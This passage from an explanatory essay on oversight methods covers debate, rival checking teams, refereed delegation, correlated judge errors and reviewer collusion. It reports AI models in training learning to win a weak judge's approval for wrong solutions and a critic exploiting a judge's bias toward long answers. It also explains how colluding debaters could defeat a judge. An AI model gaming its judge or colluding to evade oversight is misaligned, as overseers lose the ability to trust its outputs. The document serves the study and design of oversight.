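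They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another AI model rated most convincing. AI judges then became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. This is better evidence for the pattern that Michael and colleagues saw, because Khan and colleagues could compare many debaters of different strengths. The most persuasive debaters gained more when defending the right answer than the wrong one, which suggests that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on these questions.

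Judges in the story experiments had no prior beliefs about the plots because they had never read the stories. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views on controversial claims, and again found debate better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy using judges with prior beliefs, in their October 2026 experiments on 507 people.

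People who read a consultancy became slightly less accurate, falling from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but more confident. Accuracy after a debate rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but a debate that only confused people into guessing would still have raised it to 50 percent. Judging from the percentages, only about 90 people judged single debates, so 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group also started about 10 points higher and had less room to improve.

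### Gaps in knowledge and gaps in ability

The judges in the story experiments lacked only information, since people who read the stories answered roughly nine in ten such questions correctly. A debater can supply missing information with a quotation. But an unenhanced judge could read every page of an enhanced researcher's work and still lack the ability to tell whether it was right. The debater then has to find a version of the disputed step that the judge can follow, and there may not be one.

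In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied debates in which weaker AI judges could see everything the stronger AI debaters saw. Debate usually did better than consultancy, but little or no better than letting the judge answer the question directly. It could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

A group at New York University tried to create a large gap in ability between AI debaters and human judges by asking people who couldn't program to decide what a short program would output, while two AI models argued for different answers. The group gave up after two pilots with ten debates and ten consultancies each, because the models were too bad at defending wrong answers. One model claimed that 14 was less than 5. Some judges also worked out the answer themselves. The pilots provide almost no evidence about whether debate works, but they show that it is hard to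 test, because an experimenter needs questions that the judge can't answer alone and an expert who can lie well about them.

More capable AI models have since made better tests possible, though with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge, debate improved the judges' verdicts by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two. In one of the pairings where debate helped, the debater could solve 62.5 percent of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5 percent, so debate can sometimes help across a large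 gap in ability.

The critic seemed to help only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less when there was a critic and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, a human judge could easily make the same mistake with a famous expert, and an overseer can look for it by asking judges to write down which claims they checked and how.

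They also found that further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit over a single critique. That seems to conflict with Michael and colleagues, who think the prospect of another round kept their debaters honest. The difference may be due to the tasks. A critic of a faulty program can give an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that example. Arguments about superintelligent systems rarely have such a decisive counterexample, so human debaters would probably need to answer each other.

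### How debaters learn to exploit a judge

Experts who appear before the same judges for years will learn what those judges like. They might notice that one judge trusts equations, or that another always sides with whoever speaks last. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the judge may never give Bob a fair hearing.

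The clearest evidence of such learning comes from AI training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge approved its solution. As training continued, the model learned to win approval for incorrect solutions, so the judge approved more solutions while fewer were correct. The experimenters then added a critic, which was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy was slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 percent rather than 72.6, and accuracy stayed near that peak.

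At first, though, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, which was biased towards long answers. It won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques. The experimenters stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also made it harder for the critic to explain a subtle point. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Another team's experiment that year went less well because its critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

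People learn more slowly than models in training, but they can study their judges deliberately. An overseer could set word limits, rotate judges without announcing who will hear a case, and keep testing judges with debates on questions whose answers it already knows. If judges' accuracy on these tests falls as the debaters gain experience, the debaters have probably learned to manipulate them. The tests would miss manipulation that a debater saves for an important case.

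### Should the experts try to agree instead?

A debate between two experts may not help a judge who is too weak to follow it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, tested an alternative based on mediation. Two AI experts who disagree look for the particular premise or step that divides them, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge sees the discussion and usually accepts whatever answer the experts agree on. On very hard questions from expert-level tests, AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate.

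A made-up example shows where such a gain could come from. Suppose 100 disputes end with 50 correct agreements, 30 wrong agreements and 20 disputes still open. If the judge accepts every agreement and gets 60 percent of the open disputes right, 62 disputes are decided correctly. Raising the judge's accuracy on open disputes to 90 percent would only raise that number to 68. A weak judge matters much less here because the experts settle 80 of the disputes themselves.

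For the same reason, the method is badly suited to untrusted experts. The experimenters assume that both experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest expert would undermine both this method and debate. But an honest expert in a debate can keep objecting to the end, whereas in a search for agreement a more persuasive liar may talk the honest expert out of the right answer, and the judge will then see a consensus on the wrong one.

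An overseer could still have the two experts search for a crux before a debate starts. They would jointly list what they agree on and name the one or two points that divide them, then debate those points without any pressure to agree. A trusted reviewer should check the list of agreed points, since the experts might share a mistake or cooperate against the judge.

### Choices for human debaters

Experimenters usually assign sides, because they need someone to argue for the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues intended debaters to choose their own answers, so that nobody would have to lie. Letting experts choose seems better for real decisions, because a researcher who spends years defending assigned falsehoods gets a lot of practice at deceiving judges, and honest people may refuse the job. If all the available experts choose the same answer, the overseer can ask one of them to make the best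 case against it, and tell the judge that this expert was told which side to argue. Assigned sides make more sense in practice debates on settled questions, which are meant to test the judges.

Unequal skill can distort a debate, as critics of adversarial trials have long said of lawyers. In practice debates, an overseer can measure this effect by having the same two experts swap sides and argue again before a different judge. If the same person wins both times, the result reflects who argues better. For real decisions, the overseer can hold several debates on the same question with different pairs of experts and check whether the same answer keeps winning.

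Rewards also affect how people argue. If only the winner is rewarded, a debater who is behind has nothing to lose by trying a wild or misleading claim. Michael and colleagues instead scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to the debater's answer. A debater whose answer ends at 50 percent loses one point, one at 25 percent loses two, and one at 12.5 percent loses three. Someone who is behind can therefore still lose fewer points by making sound arguments.

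An overseer should exclude experts who stand to gain from one result, because no prize for debating well could outweigh a large outside interest in the answer. The overseer should also distinguish lies from mistakes. Irving and colleagues want judges to punish misleading statements that the other side exposes, but Michael and colleagues didn't require this because honest debaters sometimes misread the story they were debating. An overseer could rule that experts who invent data or alter quotations automatically lose, and leave the judge to weigh mistaken reasoning.

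A panel of judges may do better than one. Carro and colleagues reanalysed their human judges' individual answers by grouping them into panels. When confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. With simple majority voting, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Nobody has yet tested the panels in a separate experiment. Letting people discuss the case after the debate gave no further benefit. In similar panels of AI judges that all used the same model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Requiring a consensus made those panels significantly less accurate. Judges should therefore vote privately before they discuss the case.

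Adding judges helps only if they are usually right. If nine judges each have a 60 percent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 73 percent of the time, but this falls to 27 percent if each judge has only a 40 percent chance. A debater arguing for a falsehood that appeals to most people therefore does better before a large panel than before one judge. The overseer could use practice debates to learn which kinds of question most judges get wrong, and should keep those away from panels.

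Judges also need the option of declaring no result, because a debate hasn't settled the question if the judge's opinion is still changing at the end, or if one expert insists that an argument is wrong but can't say where. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind. Requiring one more round in those cases would take little extra effort.

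The overseer can also require a minimum level of confidence, but should base it on judges' past accuracy. When the judges in that experiment were at least 95 percent confident, they were right only 88 percent of the time. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, human judges were right 61.3 percent of the time overall. The 28 percent who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. A strict threshold would leave most questions undecided, and even 75 percent accuracy would be far too low for a decision such as whether to deploy a superintelligent system.

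If a debate ends without a result, the overseer should keep the safest arrangement, which for the controller means not deploying it. An expert who wants to block a sound proposal therefore doesn't have to win the debate and can do the easier task of making it confusing enough to end without a result. Overseers should record who argued whenever this happens, and repeat the debate with different experts if the same name keeps coming up.

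## Rival teams that check each other

The judge of a debate sees only the points that the two experts choose to argue about. A second team of enhanced researchers could study the problem directly, and would be about as capable as the people they were checking. We assume for now that the teams don't collude.

The simplest design is independent repetition, in which two teams do the same task without seeing each other's work and the overseer compares their answers. This suits tasks with a definite answer that the overseer can afford to pay for twice, such as a calculation or a data analysis. John Knight and Nancy Leveson describe two early uses in engineering in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed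 by too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system needed a way to tell which program was right, because both had a safe way to stop. Similarly, an overseer who can postpone deployment doesn't have to know which team is right when their answers differ.

The overseer can instead pay a second team to find faults in the first team's finished work. This suits a large product such as the controller program, which could take years to write twice. It also suits an experiment whose design may be flawed.

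In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree in advance on what each result would mean. The method suits long-running disputes that an experiment could resolve.

### Finding the first step where two answers differ

When two teams repeat a calculation and get different answers, the overseer knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. A majority vote among three teams helps only if most of them are right. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a method called refereed delegation of computation, which finds the right answer as long as at least one party is honest. They designed it for customers who rent computing power from companies they don't trust.

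A computation is a series of small steps, and each step determines what the machine's memory contains next. If two parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first step where they diverge. The referee searches for that step and checks only that one.

For example, suppose two teams simulate the controller for a million steps and report different final states. The referee asks each team for the state after step 500,000. If their answers match, the simulations diverge somewhere in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The referee keeps halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate, and reaches a single step after about twenty questions. A billion steps would take about thirty. Say the teams report the same state after step 612,438 but different states after step 612,439, which multiplies 271 by 7. Team A got 1,897 and Team B got 1,887.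 The referee does the multiplication and accepts Team A's answer.

An honest team that calculates correctly can't lose. It always reports the true state, so any state the two teams agree on must be true. The referee starts from the last agreed state, works out the next one and gets the honest team's answer, whichever step the lying team chose to dispute. In practice the state may fill gigabytes, so the teams send a short digital fingerprint of it, and they can't feasibly find a different state that matches the fingerprint later.

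The method also works with more than two teams. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) arranges the disputes as a knockout tournament, so one honest team among sixteen would need to win only about four disputes. A dishonest team could try to get the right answer rejected by submitting it and then losing on purpose. To prevent this, the overseer should treat two teams as agreeing only if their whole records match, not just their final answers.

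*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to the training of AI models, which matters here because many alignment experiments involve training small models. The referee finds the training step where the parties diverge, then the single operation within that step where they diverge. Recomputing that operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The main drawback is that at least two parties must do the whole job, but the obvious alternative, a cryptographic proof from a single party, takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

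The biggest obstacle was rounding. Computers round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and two honest parties with different hardware would appear to disagree. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of operations, which added about 60 percent overhead to training and running one small language model.

Refereed delegation fails if every party is dishonest, because the referee will still pick a winner. If both teams make the same mistake, the referee has no dispute to settle. The method also needs steps that anyone can repeat exactly, and much of research has none. Nobody can rerun a scientist's decision to study one question rather than another, to distrust an odd measurement, or to expect a superintelligent system to behave like a small model. Two teams can draw opposite conclusions from the same data without either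 breaking a rule. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the method to judging the quality of a model that the referee can't look inside, again using two competing experts, one of whom is honest. However, it still relies on an exact mathematical definition of quality.

An overseer can still use refereed delegation for part of a project. If both teams commit to the same data and analysis code, the referee can settle any dispute about the result of the analysis. The teams would then only have to debate what that result means.

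### When both teams make the same mistake

Having independent teams repeat the same work exposes an error only if they don't all make it. Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), this idea dates from 1978 and its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems, but people are trying it again now that AI has made programs cheap to write.

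Knight and Leveson tested this hope by asking 27 students at two American universities to write the same program. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million new tests.

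Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given how often each program failed, chance would have produced about 126 such tests. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when chance would have produced fewer than one.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced programmer also made several of the same mistakes as others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experimenters used students and one small program, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. They claimed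 only that the usual calculations exaggerate the benefit of extra versions, not that they are useless.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra checkers. Let n be the number of checkers and r the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If each checker's error has variance v, the average of their errors has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average for m independent checkers would have variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent checkers:

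m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is zero, every checker counts in full. If r is 1, any number of checkers counts as one. In between, the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Checkers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the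 time.

Using models from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and 0.44 between judges from the same one. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the overall correlation to 0.46, so the models may share habits of reasoning as well as facts.

People did better in Kohli's comparison, where ten people counted as about four to six independent ones. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. This probably makes people look more independent than they are.

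Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, avoided that problem by comparing experts' predictions with real outcomes. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience predicted which web page in each of 50 pairs had performed better with real visitors. They were right 48.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from chance, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Yet the experts mostly agreed with each other. The correlation between their answers was 0.54, so the fifteen were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts, and adding more similar experts could not have raised that number above 1.9. Dooskin, whose company sells an AI tool for the same job, calls the result exploratory, but it shows how a group of experts could agree strongly about something that none of them can predict.

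### Would enhanced researchers think alike?

Nobody has measured how correlated enhanced researchers' errors would be, so any answer is conjecture.

Enhanced researchers might well share more mistakes than ordinary researchers do. If all clinics used the same polygenic score, they would all favour the same genetic variants. The first enhanced researchers would also be few, and might learn from the same teachers and belong to the close community that worries Benson-Tilsen. Greater ability could also raise the correlation between their mistakes, because people who solve all the easier problems can fail only on the hard ones. When Kohli kept only the most accurate AI judge from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93, which implies that the average correlation rose to about 0.44.

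On the other hand, thousands of variants affect intelligence, so two people could have the same high score but quite different genomes. Very able people might also be better at noticing when they have absorbed a teacher's assumption.

Training probably matters more than the method of enhancement, since people who learn the same theories will tend to overlook the same alternatives. Sending the teams to different universities may not be enough, because in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. An overseer could do more by requiring the teams to use different methods, or by recruiting one team from another field. Any reduction in correlation would help, since two teams with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as five with a correlation of 0.5.

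### Paying a team to find faults

A fault-finding team needs access to everything the team it is checking had, including raw data, notes and abandoned drafts. It should report each fault in a form that trusted people can check, and the overseer should pay it for the faults those people confirm. To report a fault in the controller program, the team could supply a sequence of sensor readings that makes the program fail.

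The biggest weakness is that people who read a finished argument tend to start thinking in its terms. They may check every assumption in it and never notice one that is missing. The overseer can reduce this risk by first giving the checking team only the question and asking them to write down how they would approach it and what could go wrong. The team can then read the argument and compare it with what they wrote.

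An overseer with two fault-finding teams can estimate how correlated their errors are by giving both the same planted errors. Suppose each team finds 60 out of 100. If their errors were independent, both teams would miss the same 16 or so. If both teams miss 28, the correlation is

(0.28 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5.

This affects how much the overseer should conclude when neither team finds anything. Suppose a piece of work has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and each team would notice such a flaw 60 percent of the time. If one team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 9 percent. If both teams find nothing, it falls to about 4 percent when their errors are independent, but only to 6.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. These figures are probably too optimistic for a deliberate flaw.

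Sometimes the authors will deny that a reported fault is real, and trusted people won't be able to tell who is right. If the dispute is about how something behaves in the real world, the two sides can look for an experiment that would settle it.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Neuroscientists recently tried this in a dispute over how the brain produces consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory, led by Giulio Tononi, think consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and arises mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, such as Stanislas Dehaene, think people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, above all through the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Each camp had collected evidence for its own theory, but nobody had compared the two theories directly.

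Supporters of both theories designed the experiments together with researchers who favoured neither. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. The two camps agreed in advance on the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data without either camp.

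In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 people with scanners that track blood flow, in 102 with sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields, and in 34 patients with electrodes inside the brain. At least two laboratories used each technique. The researchers developed their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

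| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Best at the back; adding the front doesn't help | At the front too | Both areas revealed the type of image, but the front mostly didn't reveal which way it faced |
| How does activity change over time? | It continues at the back for as long as the image is visible | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout; the front mostly didn't respond when the image disappeared |
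| Which areas synchronise? | Areas within the back, for as long as the image is visible | Visual areas with the front | The back showed no sustained synchrony; the front synchronised with early visual areas |

Both theories had some success, but each failed an important test, and the researchers declined to name a winner. Supporters of the workspace theory couldn't easily blame insensitive equipment for the missing response because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same frontal brain areas had responded strongly when the image appeared.

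Agreeing on the rules didn't prevent a quarrel. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* says the wider debate has been acrimonious at times and reached a particularly low point in 2023. After the first results came out that year, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory, and argued that the experiments hadn't tested its central claims. Supporters of workspace theory later published their own interpretation of the data.

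The critics had a point about the central claims. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain because the underlying mathematics is hard to test. Either camp could therefore change the location and keep the theory. One participant, Christof Koch, who supports integrated information theory, did concede a bet. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* reports that Chalmers won. The bet was easier to settle because it had a deadline and didn't require Koch to give up his theory.

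The collaboration still achieved a lot. Both camps now have to explain the same failed predictions, and outsiders can reanalyse some of the recordings, released in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. The two camps are also still working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include supporters of each theory, describes planned tests of both in monkeys and mice.

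The neutral team is the most useful feature for an overseer, because unenhanced people may be able to run an experiment that they could never have designed. The rival experts would also have strong reasons to object to a test that unfairly favoured the other side. But the overseer needs a decision about the controller more than an answer about which theory is right, so each team should write down before the test what it will recommend after every possible result. If one team thinks the controller will work on stronger AI systems and another thinks it will fail, they could agree to test it on the strongest system that people can safely contain. The first team would commit to withdrawing the design if the controller fails. The second would commit to dropping its objection if the controller works, or to saying in advance which difference between that system and a stronger one would still worry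 it.

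## How enhanced reviewers could come to collude

Debates and rival teams help an overseer only if enhanced researchers are willing to expose each other's mistakes. Reviewers collude when they play down a flaw they have noticed, keep quiet about it, or choose not to look for flaws. Rivals who honestly miss the same flaw are not colluding.

### Bargains, favours and shared silence

The most obvious kind of collusion is an explicit bargain, such as two researchers agreeing to approve each other's work, or an author offering a reviewer money or a job to keep quiet. A bargain leaves something for an investigator to find, such as a payment or a partner who regrets the deal.

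Reviewers can also exchange leniency without ever discussing it. One reviewer lets a doubtful assumption pass, and the author is lenient in return when it is her turn to review. They continue because it suits them both, and they may think of it as ordinary courtesy. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found something similar in 1997 when they studied applications for Swedish medical research grants. Committee members couldn't score applicants they had ties to, but the rest of the committee still gave those applicants higher marks than their records seemed to justify.

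Enhanced reviewers may keep quiet about a problem even when they expect no favour in return. For example, three enhanced researchers who have never met might each find the same flaw in the controller, one that would give enhanced people more influence over the AI system. If all three want that influence, each may decide not to report the flaw. They might also keep quiet out of loyalty, because a scandal about one enhanced researcher would harm the rest.

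A survey of doctors gives some idea of how common unprompted silence is. Catherine DesRoches and colleagues reported in 2010 that 17 percent of the American doctors they surveyed knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague where they worked, and that a third of those doctors hadn't reported the colleague. The most common reason they gave was that they thought someone else was dealing with the problem, so loyalty can't explain all of this silence.

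Shared silence is the hardest kind of collusion to find because the reviewers exchange no messages, payments or favours. The only sign is a missing criticism, and honest reviewers miss flaws too. If each of three honest reviewers would notice a serious flaw 60 percent of the time, all three would miss it 6 percent of the time if their errors were independent, and more often if they tended to miss the same flaws. An overseer who later discovered the flaw could not tell whether the reviewers had colluded or made an honest mistake. Questioning them might not help either, since each could confess only to their own decision to stay silent.

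### What collusion costs each protocol

Complexity theorists have worked out what a verifier gains by questioning two provers instead of one. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced the idea and compared it to checking the alibi of two suspects. The suspects can prepare a joint story for as long as they like, but once the questioning starts, they sit in separate rooms and neither knows what the interrogator has asked the other.

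The separation matters because a single prover can adjust each answer to fit the questions she has already heard. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) describes a way to prevent this. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other. If the claim is false, almost any set of answers fixed in advance would fail the verifier's tests. So to pass, the first prover has to adjust at least one answer to the questions she has heard, and the second prover doesn't know which one.

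With 100 questions, the repeated question has about a 1 percent chance of exposing the lie. If the verifier runs the whole procedure 1,000 times, the provers' chance of going undetected falls to about one in 23,000. This holds even if the provers talk to each other between runs, as long as they can't talk during one.

One prover can convince a verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE), the same class that debate can settle. Babai and colleagues proved that two separated provers can do the same for every problem in NEXP (MIP = NEXP), which includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to write down. A claim 300 characters long could have a proof with more characters than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the verifier could still check it quickly with the provers' help. Nobody has proved that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, so Babai and colleagues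 call the increase in power only "apparently huge", but most theorists believe it is real. Using more than two provers does not extend the class beyond NEXP.

If the two provers could talk during the questioning, they would be equivalent to a single prover and the verifier would lose this gain. Neither planning together beforehand nor knowing each other perfectly helps them, because they still can't predict the verifier's random choices. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that enhanced people would be unusually good at predicting their colleagues' answers. But the theorem covers only claims with an exact mathematical meaning, and an overseer may be able to keep two researchers apart for an afternoon of questions but not for their whole careers.

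Debate lets the debaters hear everything each other says, and instead protects the judge by requiring that at least one of them want to expose the other's errors. Ben-Or and colleagues mention a related model by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz in which all but one of the experts may be dishonest. In that model, two experts are enough for a verifier to settle any problem in PSPACE if one of them is honest, but the guarantee no longer holds if both are dishonest.

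The prime-counting debate shows how this would happen. Alice overstates the number of primes below a million by one, then splits the range in half and gives a count for each half, one of which is correct. Bob is supposed to challenge the incorrect count, but if he is colluding with her, he challenges the correct one. After about twenty rounds, the judge uses a calculator to confirm that Alice is right about a single number, and accepts a false total despite having followed every rule. In a less formal debate, Bob could deliberately argue badly. The judge would in effect be listening to one dishonest adviser, but would probably be more confident than with one adviser alone, because someone seemed to have argued the other side.

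When rival teams collude, their agreement is falsely reassuring. The referee has no dispute to settle in refereed delegation, and silence from fault-finding teams becomes much less informative. In the earlier example, silence from two independent teams cut the chance of a serious flaw from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

If there is also a one-in-four chance that both teams are colluding with the authors and would hide any flaw they found, their silence lowers the chance of a flaw only to 8.5 percent, barely below the 9 percent that one honest team's silence would give. Hiring more teams wouldn't bring it below about 6 percent unless doing so also made collusion less likely.

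Collusion does the least damage to checks that don't need a second enhanced expert. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid step even if the researchers collude, and unenhanced reviewers can read the controller program without their cooperation. But the overseer may still need enhanced people to advise on whether a theorem is about the right thing, and if they collude, they could all give the same bad advice.

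### The price of a reviewer's silence

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. It has three parties: a firm's owner (the principal), a worker (the agent), and a supervisor who watches the worker for the owner. The owner sees how much the worker produces but can't tell whether he worked hard or had an easy job. The supervisor sometimes finds out, and she can hide her evidence from the owner but can't forge any.

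If the job was easy, the worker wants to hide this from the owner, who would otherwise expect more work for the same pay. He can offer the supervisor part of what he would gain from her silence. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for her evidence as the worker would pay her to hide it. Tirole showed that the owner can do as well with contracts that leave no room for a profitable side deal as with any others, but such contracts cost more than employing a supervisor who would never take a bribe.

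With enhanced researchers, the overseer is the principal, the author is the agent, and a rival who reviews the author's work is the supervisor. Say the author gains 100 if the overseer accepts a flawed result, and the reviewer has proof of the flaw. If the overseer offers her 50 to report it, the author can offer her 75 to keep quiet, and both author and reviewer will be better off. A reward above 100 would remove the temptation, since the author would have to pay more for her silence than it was worth to him.

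This solution has limits in research. A reviewer who finds a sensor reading that makes the controller fail has evidence that anyone can confirm, much as in Tirole's model, but one who doubts a conceptual argument does not. A large reward for doubts would encourage reviewers to invent them. The author might also want influence over a superintelligent system, and no overseer could offer a reward worth as much.

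In Tirole's model, the supervisor colludes by misreporting what she has found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the agent pays her beforehand not to monitor him. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring takes little effort and is likely to produce information. An overseer of research couldn't rely on that, because a thorough review takes weeks and often finds nothing. A reviewer who never looked would also have no evidence to hide, and could truthfully say that she knew of no flaw.

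Reviewers who expect favours in return don't need bribes. Let b be what mutual leniency is worth to a reviewer in each round of reviewing, and let D be a number between 0 and 1 by which she discounts each later round. If the exchange continues indefinitely, its total value to her is

b + Db + D²b + … = b / (1 − D).

If she exposes her colleague, she collects a reward once and the favours stop. Exposing him therefore benefits her only if the reward is greater than b / (1 − D), which is ten times b when D is 0.9. At that value of D, if leniency saves her the equivalent of $20,000 a year, the overseer would have to offer more than $200,000. The multiple is 20 when D is 0.95 and 2 when D is 0.5. If her own work has already passed this round's review, she risks losing only his leniency in later rounds, so with D at 0.9 the reward must exceed nine times b.

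D depends on how patient the reviewer is and how likely the two are to review each other again. If she discounts the next round by a factor of 0.95 for impatience and has a 50% chance of meeting the same colleague again, D is about 0.475 and a reward of just under twice b is enough. b can also be larger than it first appears. In a close community, all the other members might stop favouring someone who exposes one of them, so b would have to include the favours she expected from everyone.

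The formula assumes she cares only about rewards and favours. If the flaw could also hurt her, avoiding that harm counts towards the reward, and she may report the flaw without payment.

### Reviewer rings in computer science

Reviewers have colluded in computer science, where researchers publish many of their most important results at large conferences and review each other's submissions. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes a collusion ring at an unnamed AI and machine-learning conference. The conferences Littman knows have about 5,000 reviewers and accept 15 to 25 percent of papers. One received 10,000 submissions in a year, up from a previous record of 1,000 six years earlier.

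Organisers hide authors' names from reviewers, and reviewers bid for the papers they feel qualified to judge. In the ring, authors told each other the titles of their papers, tried to get assigned to review one another's papers without declaring the conflict of interest, and wrote very positive reviews. Colluders sometimes sent threatening messages to honest reviewers. Because these conferences limit how many papers they accept, the papers the ring got accepted took places from other people's deserving papers.

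Some members of such a ring may be unwilling. Littman wrote about collusion rings partly because of a case in another field, computer architecture, in which a junior researcher may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible ring. He hoped to help people whom senior researchers had trapped into colluding. If senior members can damage someone's career, that person can lose much more than the favours by leaving.

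Littman also recalls a 2014 experiment at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected almost 60 percent of the papers that the other accepted. When decisions depend this much on luck, a guaranteed friendly reviewer is very valuable to an author, and praise for a mediocre paper doesn't look unusual.

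*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) analyses rings in which each reviewer favours a paper by the next, and the last favours a paper by the first. Someone looking only for pairs of reviewers who praised each other's papers would miss a ring of three or more.

Nobody knows how common these rings are. Littman doesn't say how large his was, and later research mostly measures what a ring could do undetected, not how often reviewers collude. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection methods on two realistic sets of conference bids. In one set, colluders could get assigned to up to 30 percent of each other's papers without being detected. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) also relies on artificial rings, because peer-review records are confidential and no data set marks which reviewers colluded.

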